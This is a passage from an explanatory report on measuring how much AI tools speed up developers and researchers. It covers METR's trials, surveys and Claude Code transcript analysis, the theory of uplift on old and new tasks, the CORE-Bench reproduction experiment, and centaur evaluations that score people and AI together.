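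METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. It would also let METR compare what people produce in a month, including work they would not have attempted without AI, though someone would have to judge the value of that work. However, METR expects this design to worsen the selection bias among developers, since anyone who joins might have to do all their work without AI.

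Randomising developers also gives less precise results, because differences between people no longer cancel out. Suppose developers' times on comparable work typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time). With 57 developers split into two groups, the 95% interval around a true effect of zero would run from 23% less time to 30% more, however many tasks each person did. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would narrow it somewhat.

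METR could instead choose a fixed set of tasks itself. Developers could not then withhold the tasks that suit AI, and every result would be for the same work. But the measured speedup would depend on which tasks METR chose. In the ten-task example, it could be anything from 1.1x to 4x, depending on how many of the fast tasks were included. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that studies with assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Assigned tasks also remove developers' familiarity with their own code, one of the likely reasons for the slowdown in the first trial. Developers who won't work without AI may still refuse to take part.

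METR avoided that last problem in its November 2026 pilot, which compared two models and required nobody to work without AI. The pilot found a 1.8x speedup. This randomised result is newer than those of the repeat trial, but it comes from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its research posts. Speeding up a script gives a person a number to improve and quick feedback on each attempt, so the gain may be smaller on work with vaguer goals. Repeating such comparisons for each new model would show how much faster people were becoming, but METR would still need one comparison with no AI to work out their uplift.

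### Asking people instead

Questionnaires are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents, in three ways, how much AI increased the value of their work, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

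These figures are much higher than those from the trials. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, about when developers in the first trial were slower with AI, though the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. METR's own staff, who knew how far the first trial's participants had overestimated their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

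Surveys have selection effects too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't. A trial that requires people to work without AI probably loses AI enthusiasts, while a survey about AI may attract them, so the two may be biased in opposite directions.

METR also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median respondent said 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and it had to estimate the salaries. It suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, with a probability announced in advance. People would then have a reason to name the payment they really need to go without AI, and METR would learn how strongly they object instead of losing them from the trial. But the payment would only show what AI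 is worth to the worker, and much of the value of any extra output goes to the employer.

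## METR's Claude Code transcripts: the tasks people choose to give AI

In February 2026, METR published an attempt to estimate uplift from logs of past work, which, unlike a trial, doesn't require people to work without AI. A METR researcher took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven technical staff had produced in January 2026, estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, and compared that with the time the staff had spent on it. The staff appeared to have worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, but the researcher believes their real productivity gain was substantially lower.

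### From a transcript to a time saving

The calculation gives one number for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The researcher estimated the time people spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once, even if the person wrote to several agents in it. Someone who writes to one agent at 9:02 and another at 9:06, goes to a meeting, and writes again at 10:15 is counted as active for 20 minutes. This method can overstate the time, because a one-line message counts as a full ten minutes. It can also understate it, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing counts as zero.

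To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o first condensed each transcript, summarising what the agent did but keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. It gave no credit for work that the person rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. The hours people spent on failed attempts still count as time with AI, so failures rightly lower the factor.

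The judge inferred that a task had failed if the person asked for the work to be redone, and that it had succeeded if they moved on without complaint. Work with a mistake that nobody noticed during the session therefore counts as a success.

The researcher compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and a fifth estimated it for eight transcripts based on the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimate was usually within a factor of two to three of the human one, and the correlation between them was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic had earlier reported correlations of 0.67 for people and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in estimating the time for a different set of software tasks.

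A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error, though. A judge that doubled every estimate would have the same correlation, and METR's judge gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases. The human figures were also guesses, not measurements, and the developers in METR's first trial had guessed badly. The researcher thinks the method can tell a 1x saving from a 10x or 100x one, but that its results shouldn't be read more precisely than that. Epoch AI has since adapted the method to the repository of OpenAI's Codex, using pull requests instead of transcripts, and cautions that METR's validation doesn't directly apply to this version.

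### Seven people, seven factors

METR gives these averages for each staff member:

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 |
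| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 |

The range of 1.5x to 13x is wider than the one in the table because it allows for day-to-day variation. The researcher calls each factor a soft upper bound on that person's uplift, partly because the judge tends to overestimate. Staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have finished it by hand sooner than the generic engineer assumed in the judge's estimates. The judge also assessed each transcript separately, so it could credit the same work twice if someone quit a failed session without complaining and started again in a new one.

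On a few days, the researcher asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made them on that day's tasks. Every answer was below the factor estimated from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. By contrast, developers in the first trial overestimated their gains, reporting a speedup when AI had slowed them down.

The factor also covers only the hours that people spent with Claude Code. Suppose someone codes with it for four hours at 4x and spends the other four hours of the workday in meetings. They do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so their overall uplift is 2.5x. The factor is only a soft upper bound on overall uplift, because people might gain even more from AI on work that the transcripts leave out, such as writing with a chatbot. The researcher who did the analysis thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

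### Several agents at once

Staff member A had the highest factor and the most agents running. He keeps separate copies of a project so that agents can work on different changes without interfering. He writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes lets an agent run alone for one to three hours or more while he starts others. He often has at least ten terminal sessions open. This is delegation, while colleagues who rarely ran more than one agent were probably using AI more for assistance.

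In A's most extreme transcript, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a written specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand. The researcher divided each ten-minute window among the sessions A was using at the time, so this session was assigned about four minutes, which gives a factor of 196x. The mean and median across his transcripts were fairly close, so such cases don't explain his high average.

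Running agents in parallel raises the time savings factor almost automatically. If a person supervises three agents for an hour and each finishes a job that would take two hours by hand, the factor is 6x, compared with 2x for one agent. Three agents produce three times as much value as one only if the jobs are equally useful, and a person would normally start with the most useful job. If the second job is worth half as much as the first and the third a quarter as much, three agents produce 1.75 times as much value as one. METR considers it unclear whether the higher factor is a real productivity gain, since the additional tasks may matter less.

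The data also don't establish that running more agents caused the higher factors. Dividing each person's factor by their average number of main agents still leaves A at 5x and G at 2x, and among D, E and F, the person with the most agents had the lowest factor. A may be better at writing instructions or have work that is easier to split up. But trials could understate uplift if they leave out parallel work. METR's developers worked on one issue at a time, and the researcher suggests that future trials let people work on several issues at once or assign larger ones that suit several agents.

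### Old tasks, new tasks and value

All of these factors describe work that people chose to do with AI available. In a note on task substitution, where people change their tasks because AI has made some of them quicker, METR separates three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work a person would do on a typical day without AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time saved on the work they choose once they have AI, including any parts they still do by hand. Value uplift compares what their work is worth before and after they have AI, even if the tasks change.

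Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define the time savings as follows. For each kind of task, let a be the hours it takes without AI and b the hours with AI. Let m be how many the person does before AI and n how many she does afterwards. Adding up over all kinds of task,

uplift on old tasks = sum of (a × m) / sum of (b × m)

uplift on new tasks = sum of (a × n) / sum of (b × n)

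They then prove that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour without AI, and she writes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

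Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x, so in eight hours she could do 1.33 times as much of everything she did before. If that is worth 1.33 times as much, her value uplift is at least 1.33x, because she would only switch to a different mix of tasks if it were worth at least as much to her.

Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5x. In eight hours without AI, she could have done two thirds of each task, worth two thirds of what she produces now. Before AI, she chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two thirds of her output today. Her value uplift is therefore at most 1.5x.

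The uplift in value depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x. If every pull request needed exactly one document, she would write 5.33 of each and all three uplifts would be 1.33x, the figure that Amdahl's law gives when half the work becomes twice as fast. The gap between the uplifts widens as AI gets faster. In METR's more extreme example, where a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

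*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft that preceded the proof, shows how wide the range can be. Suppose AI makes a tenth of a person's former work five times as fast. Her output rises by 8.7% if she needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, by 17.5% if she keeps dividing her time in the same way, and by 400% if the faster work can fully replace everything else. METR (2026) tests a range of such assumptions when it estimates researcher uplift at Anthropic, because nobody knows how well extra code can substitute for the other things research needs.

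The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly, but the developers in the first trial didn't know how much it helped them. Someone who spends more of her time on work that AI only seems to speed up could end up with a value uplift below her uplift on old tasks. People also use AI to learn how to use it, which takes time now for a gain later. The boundary between one task and another is often arbitrary too. METR notes that problems like these could reverse the inequality in practice.

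Logs of AI use usually cover only the part of people's new tasks that they did with AI, which is likely the part with the largest time savings. Anthropic estimates that its Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%, based on Claude being regularly used for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and cutting the time for that work by 80%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, even though the 11% refers to people's old work. Claude may well translate the paragraphs a translator pastes into it five times as fast as the translator could, but that doesn't make the rest of the job five times as fast.

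### Cadillac tasks

A Cadillac task is one that a person does only because AI has made it easier. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than to making every car cheaper. Someone who buys the Cadillac at that price has a better car, but she hasn't gained the full difference between the two prices, because she would never have paid the Cadillac's full price.

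*Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began using Claude Code to build apps for himself once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The same apps would previously have taken him months, so he saved an enormous amount of time. But he had built almost nothing of the kind before, even when earlier AI tools had already reduced the time needed. The point at which he started shows roughly what the apps were worth to him. If, say, an app would have taken 300 hours by hand and 20 hours with the earlier tools, and he built it only when it took one hour, it was worth between one and 20 hours of his time. Counting it as 300 hours of work overstates its value by a factor of at least 15.

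No fixed correction can remove this error. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor, since a task that someone would never have done by hand could take arbitrarily long that way. Even a few minutes a day on such tasks can distort the total. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He would seem to do about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, although the rest of his work is no faster.

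Tasks that a person lacked the skill to do are an exception that matters for research. If she never did a task, that shows only that it was worth less to her than the effort it would have taken. Without the skill, that effort may have been very large, so the task may still have been valuable. A researcher who can now run an experiment that she could not have programmed may gain a lot from it.

### How much of the work is new

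The transcript study has a little evidence on this, from one staff member who estimated times from eight code changes. By METR's count, that person would not have made 3.5 of the changes without AI, and those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the person's estimated time without AI. If they were worthless, a factor of 5x on that person's work would shrink to 2.65x. They were presumably worth something, so the right figure would be between 2.65x and 5x.

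Staff at Anthropic estimated a smaller share. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included interactive dashboards, documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Some of it, such as small tools, probably speeds up other tasks later. Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide (Anthropic, *Claude at Work Survey*), so the 27% is a rough average. The question asked about work that no one would have done without Claude, so work that a colleague would have done instead doesn't count, even if it was new to the person answering. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic warns that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits or responded because they were especially enthusiastic about it.

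In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a more recent case study of what engineers' spending on AI measures, engineers say much of their use of coding agents is for work outside their usual tasks, in unfamiliar code or on jobs they would otherwise have put off. They also say that part of this use produces nothing valuable.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers offers a check on the inequality. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in value, and speed should exceed value if people have taken on new tasks that take little time with AI. To measure value, METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, what fraction of the value they would have produced without it, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them. Answers to the first two questions should have matched but differed noticeably, so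 people seem to have found value hard to judge.

METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 3.9x from that alone, with little gain in value. The gap may be small because few respondents did this kind of work, or because people who feel much faster also rate their work as more valuable. METR suspects that some respondents would have given lower answers if they had thought about the questions longer.

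The sample is also far from random. METR's emails had a 2% response rate, many respondents came through GitHub, X or the professional networks of METR's staff, and METR paid about 70% of them, $200 on average. The survey is therefore better evidence of which of the two uplifts is larger than of how large each one is.

The transcripts can be roughly compared with solo scores. Anthropic puts METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in January 2026, at about five hours. If b = 1, an agent with that horizon completes 71% of two-hour tasks. Someone who delegated every such task, spent half an hour on instructions and checking for each, and redid the failures by hand would get an uplift of about 1.9x. The median factor among METR's seven staff members was 3.9x. If 47% of that median person's work was also new and worth nothing, the factor would be 2.1x. The transcripts are therefore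 too imprecise to show that the solo score understated what these people gained.

### Why agents succeed more often in usage data

Logs of AI use can also make agents look more capable than they do on benchmarks. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, directly compares its results with METR's time horizons. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. The samples date from November 2025, and most involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person working alone would have needed.

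On the API, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours, and reached 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's horizon for Sonnet 4.5 is two hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell more slowly with task length, and a straight line through the data would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

Part of this difference comes from human help. On Claude.ai, users can split a long job into steps and correct Claude after each one, while the API sample contains only single exchanges. The 19-hour figure is also extrapolated far beyond the average task, which Claude estimated at 3.1 hours. Errors in Claude's estimates of task length would make success seem to depend less on length than it does, and so move the crossing point to a longer task length.

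Anthropic says its sample has a selection bias, because users bring tasks they are more confident will work. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one kind of eight-hour task and 10% of another. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%. If users know the difference and nine out of ten tasks they bring are of the first kind, its success rate in the logs is 82%, even though the agent is no better, because the logs contain few of the tasks it usually fails.

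In interviews with the company, Anthropic's own staff also said they delegate work that is easy to check, well defined, boring, or unimportant enough that code quality doesn't matter. They keep design decisions and work that depends on knowledge Claude doesn't have. One engineer doesn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than about ten minutes. METR's first trial suggests that AI helps least with the kinds of tasks they keep, so success rates on the tasks they delegate are weak evidence of how well Claude would do on the rest.

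The same bias makes progress hard to see. When a better model comes out, people give it harder versions of the same kinds of task, so its success rate in the logs may be the same as the older model's. Fixed benchmarks avoid this because every model gets the same tasks.

Choosing tasks well is still a source of uplift, and usage data can show how often people's choices turn out well. METR also values transcripts because they capture kinds of failure that a curated benchmark may miss, and it counts a single impressive success in them as evidence of what an agent can do.

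## CORE-Bench: agents near a perfect score, people twice as fast

METR's trials measured people on different tasks from those used to score their AI models alone. CORE-Bench allows a closer comparison because some of its creators later ran a randomised experiment on the same kind of work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave participants an agent that had solved 97.4% of the benchmark's tasks alone. Participants with the agent finished about twice as fast as those working without AI.

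### Rerunning a paper's code

CORE-Bench tests computational reproducibility, which means obtaining a paper's results again from its authors' own code and data. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* calls this a far more limited task than replication, which can involve running a whole study again with new human subjects. It is still often difficult, because the code may depend on unlisted old versions of software or on a dataset that has since moved. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2022 challenge, independent researchers could completely reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

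Siegel and colleagues built the benchmark from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file (the authors' notes on how to use the code). It has to install the right software, work out the right command and run it, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy at a certain point in training. It gets credit for a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. In September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the tasks at this level.

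Some programs give slightly different results each time they run, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

This is a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain 95% of future results. Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is 4.30 for three runs, so an answer could be about five standard deviations from the mean and still pass. But if all three runs gave the same number, s was zero and the interval had no width, so an agent could fail because of a tiny rounding difference.

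### Faults that only strong agents exposed

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions). The same model scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the benchmark's developers, reports that checking the answers by hand raised the score to 95%. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected answers on eight tasks, and a ninth task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists the cost of the run as $87, which is about $2 a paper.

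Nadgir and colleagues then searched the agents' logs for further problems. They used language models to flag suspicious runs, read those runs themselves, and found faults in 31 of the 45 test tasks. Fifteen tasks had errors, and 20 let an agent find the answer without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems. One task asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. Another asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these faults, because they were often stuck on conflicts between software versions.

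Correcting the benchmark could have raised or lowered scores, because errors in the answer key make an agent's score too low and shortcuts make it too high. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten. On the resulting 39 tasks, called CORE-Bench v1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent scored 100%. In the paper's text, the next four agents tied at 97.4%, one task short of a perfect score, but the results table lists five.

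The benchmark can no longer rank these agents. With only 39 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 91%. The scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning solved 51% of the tasks with CORE-Agent and 95% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent.

### The experiment

Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 papers, ten that had won awards at machine-learning conferences and ten from social science. They picked one published number or finding from each as the target. The participants were five of the study's authors, all with a master's degree in data science and experience of this kind of work. None of them worked on a paper they had come across during the selection.

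Each participant attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and one without, for a total of 25 sessions of each kind. Nadgir and colleagues assigned the papers and conditions at random within these limits. In sessions without the agent, participants could search the web but not use generative AI. In the other sessions, they used GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting, the combination that had scored 97.4% alone. They gave it a standard prompt with instructions to run the paper's code without changing the scientific logic and to ask for help if it was still stuck after two or three attempts. Every session had a limit of three hours.

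To compare the two conditions, Nadgir and colleagues fitted

log T = α + β × M + γ(paper) + δ(person)

T is the length of a session, and M is 1 if the person worked without the agent and 0 otherwise. The terms γ and δ account for differences in paper difficulty and in people's speed. The estimate of β was 0.75, and e^0.75 is about 2.1, so sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The p-value was 0.0018, using standard errors that allow for correlation between the same person's results. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6x to 2.8x.

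Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with it did. The regression counts those five as finishing in exactly three hours, so it underestimates the uplift. If each would have taken six hours without the limit, the estimate would rise to about 2.4x. Even at 30 hours each, it would be only about 3.3x, because the regression averages logarithms and the other 20 sessions would not change.

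### Why the gain was not larger

Participants reported that in 19 of the 25 sessions the agent did all the work except the two steps they had to do themselves, starting the machine and starting the agent. The speedup was still only 2.11x, mainly because time spent waiting for the agent counted. Each session was timed from the first recorded timestamp to the last, minus breaks such as lunch, plus any analysis afterwards. If the agent worked for 50 minutes while the participant watched or did something else at the desk, all 50 minutes were included.

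Agents could also do little to shorten part of each session. The papers' code was meant to take up to about 45 minutes to run, but it took longer in one session. Downloads added time. If the first result didn't match the paper, the instructions called for two more runs, which the agent in one session did in parallel to save time.

Suppose a paper takes 120 minutes by hand, including 30 minutes of waiting for the code to run. At 2.11x, the session with the agent takes 57 minutes, including the same 30 minutes of waiting. The other 90 minutes of work shrink to 27, a speedup of 3.3x. If the participant is needed for only ten of the 57 minutes, the time she spends on the paper falls by a factor of 12. Nadgir and colleagues did not record how long participants paid attention, so the data cannot show which of these figures is closest to a researcher's real speedup.

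The agent also ran into obstacles, and each one made the session longer. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 in the 25 sessions, 74 while the agent set up the software and only eight while it extracted the results. They ranged from a missing PDF tool to code that ran only on an old version of the R programming language. The agent fully or partly resolved nearly all of them without help. In one session, the code crashed and the agent eventually proposed using the version of R that the README specified. The participant thought the agent could have saved more than half an hour by following the README from the start.

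A better score would hardly have helped. If a person waits 57 minutes for the agent and redoes any failure by hand in 120 minutes, her uplift is

120 / (57 + (1 − p) × 120)

where p is the agent's success rate. The uplift is 1.03x at a success rate of 50%, 1.48x at 80%, 2.00x at 97.4% and 2.11x at 100%. Near the top of the scale, only a faster agent or less waiting can raise it much, and neither appears in the score. On the benchmark, an agent in Codex CLI gets the same credit for an answer after five minutes as after 44.

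### What people still did

In the other six sessions, participants helped the agent during setup, while it ran code, or when a result differed from the published one. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the participant told it to look up the right one in the paper. Another used the settings in the code instead of those in the paper. A third tested the code briefly and worked out that training all 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days. It asked the participant, and they decided to use models that the paper's authors had already trained.

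These decisions each took a person little time, but without them the agent could have produced a number for the wrong experiment or kept the machine busy for days. Benchmark tasks are written so that no one has to make such decisions.

Participants did little of the checking themselves. According to their questionnaires, the agent compared its own result with the paper's in 22 sessions, and the participant and the agent did so together in two more. The remaining session produced no result to compare. Relying on the agent was reasonable in the experiment because the published number was available. A researcher who asks an agent for a new result has no such number and would probably need to spend longer on checking.

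### Papers that might not reproduce

Every paper in the benchmark came from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code together with the software it needs, and Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose results they could reproduce themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes this as a clear selection bias towards projects that already work. An agent that gets no answer on the benchmark has therefore failed, whereas someone who gets no answer from an ordinary paper can spend a long time working out whether they have failed or the paper's code cannot produce the result.

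Nadgir and colleagues did not require the papers in the experiment to be reproducible, and deliberately included two that earlier replicators had found imperfect. Participants matched the published result in 18 of 25 sessions (72%) with the agent and 15 of 25 without it. At least one attempt succeeded for 18 of the 20 papers. Counting only those 18 papers, people with the agent succeeded 78% to 86% of the time, depending on how the sessions were divided among papers. That is still below the 97.4% the agent scored alone on the benchmark, though with so few sessions, chance could explain much of the gap.

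The experiment's papers were still easier to reproduce than many. Nadgir and colleagues required available code and data, Python or R, a clearly defined target and a short running time. Award-winning machine-learning papers may also be better documented than most.

### Speed and missed errors

A larger trial found no measurable benefit from AI assistance. Its 288 researchers worked in 103 randomly assigned teams, according to *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, an early version of the paper. Some teams worked without AI, some had AI assistance, and some only guided an AI with as little input as possible. They reproduced results from published social science articles and looked for errors in them. The published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), reports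 that assisted teams had no measurable advantage and detected fewer major errors. The AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the results.

The early version came out in 2025, so the teams had weaker models than GPT-5.4, and the 37% is probably out of date. The finding about errors is harder to dismiss. If a paper's code contains a mistake, an agent can run it and match the published number exactly, because the same mistake affected both results. Nadgir and colleagues asked participants for one matching number, so a session that missed a serious error in the analysis could count as a success. They also point out that reproducing a paper by hand teaches a person about its code and data, a benefit that session times don't measure.

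The agents' confidence does little to show which answers need checking. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on CORE-Bench v1.1 and asked each how sure it was of its answers. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A researcher with 100 of these answers would have to check them all to find the seven or so wrong ones.

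### One agent, five participants

The experiment is good evidence that this agent made these five people faster at this task. But because they also wrote the study, they may have worked less hard without AI, even if unintentionally. Nadgir and colleagues published detailed logs of the sessions to address this. The sample of 20 papers was too small to test whether the gain differed between machine learning and social science.

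The conditions also suited AI, because participants were new to the code and could stop once they had a result, like the engineers in Google's trial and unlike the developers in METR's first one. The 2.11x figure covers only one task. If reproducing results takes up a tenth of a researcher's week, that speedup raises her overall output by about 6% under Amdahl's law.

The experiment's most important limitation for converting scores into uplift is that it tested only one agent. That agent scored 97.4% alone and gave people a 2.11x speedup, but we can't tell from one pair of numbers how uplift changes with the score. A third condition with GPT-5, which scored 84.6% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in Codex CLI, would have shown whether the 13-point difference in scores affected the speedup.

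## Tests that score people and AI together

In the reproducibility experiment, the agent's score came from one set of tasks and the participants' speedup from another. *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes tests that people and AI take together, called centaur evaluations. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a person and a computer playing as one team. The evaluator scores the team's joint result on a task. To measure what the AI adds, the evaluator also has people do similar tasks without it.

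### The case for scoring teams

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They say Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly want to keep human labour economically relevant. The paper's suggestions include recruiting crowdworkers, running permanent leaderboards, and using randomised trials to find out how a team's output changes when one of its inputs does. For example, a trial could give the same people a different model, or give the same model to people with more training.

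Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks steer what AI developers build. A company that competes on solo scores has a reason to make its systems better at replacing people, and little reason to make them ask questions, express uncertainty or adapt to whoever is using them. They want developers to report team scores alongside solo scores, and agree that a self-driving car needs testing by itself. They give little direct evidence that team tests would change what companies build, but the case for measuring teams doesn't depend on that effect.

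Their evidence that AI can help or harm depending on how people use it is more relevant to uplift. They cite a study by Chen and Chan of creative work with a language model. Non-experts who had the model comment on their own drafts came closer to expert quality. Experts who let the model do most of the writing produced worse work, because its text anchored their thinking. A score for the model working alone could not have predicted both results.

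Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test that uses real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI working at different times. The last two are close to assistance and delegation. Evaluators would record how many issues were resolved, how long that took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything from working with it.

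### CentaurEval's problems

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested three of those four conditions, all but the one closest to delegation. Its 45 problem templates cover software development, machine-learning engineering and data science, at three levels of difficulty. Each template starts from a fairly basic programming problem. One easy example is to count the numbers up to a given limit that read the same in both directions when written in binary. Checking every number is simple but too slow when the limit is a billion, so a good solution has to use a pattern.

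Luo and colleagues then added things to each problem that AI handles poorly, such as vague requirements, diagrams, badly documented old code and business rules. They also added repetitive work and little-known algorithms, so that a person working by hand would run short of time. A program fills in the details of each template to produce many versions of the same problem.

Luo and colleagues kept a template only if, working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten. This selection keeps the solo AI score on CentaurEval low, so the score is a poor measure of how well these models could program in general. Some of the difficulty may also be artificial, because they deliberately made the task descriptions wordy so that language models would struggle to parse them. Participants nevertheless rated the tasks 4.07 out of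 5 for how well they reflected real-world challenges.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

The 45 participants were students or recent graduates in computer science and related subjects, and all regularly used coding agents. Each attempted four tasks over two sessions a day apart, with an hour per task. They did two tasks with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4 and two without AI. Luo and colleagues balanced the order of tasks and conditions across participants, so practice and tiredness should not have favoured either condition.

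The agent also attempted 450 tasks, once with no help and once with a researcher who removed only technical obstacles, such as a missing software package or incorrect file permissions. A solution counted as a success only if it passed every hidden test, including limits on running time and memory.

| Condition | Attempts | Tasks solved | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 450 | 0.67% | 19.2% |
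| AI with technical obstacles removed | 450 | 2.89% | 30.1% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.89% | 33.5% |
| Person with AI | 90 | 31.11% | 50.3% |

People solved 28 of their 90 tasks with AI and 17 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). If every failure is counted as a full hour, AI cut the average time per task from 53 minutes to 47, and people with AI solved 1.9 times as many tasks per hour. If they had delegated every task to the agent and redone the failures by hand, they would have saved almost no time, because the agent alone solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

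In CentaurEval, the agent's solo score understated the uplift, but the way Luo and colleagues chose the tasks made this almost inevitable. If they had kept only tasks that the agent nearly always solved, people could have added almost nothing to its score. CentaurEval shows that an agent with a solo score near zero can still be useful, but it can't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

With AI, people solved two more easy problems, four more medium ones and five more hard ones, out of 30 attempts at each level. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps most on the hardest problems, which fits the data, though five tasks is a small number. The joint success rate fell from 43% on easy problems to 23% on hard ones, which contradicts their description of joint performance as stable across difficulty levels.

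### What the best participants did with the AI

Participants filled in a questionnaire about how they had used the AI. All 45 had it write repetitive code, and most had it fix errors, so neither habit distinguishes the best performers. The clearest difference was that 12 of the 15 people with the best results said they had used the AI to suggest a fundamentally different approach or algorithm, compared with 11 of the other 30. Six of the top 15 had it tidy up or optimise existing code, compared with 23 of the others.

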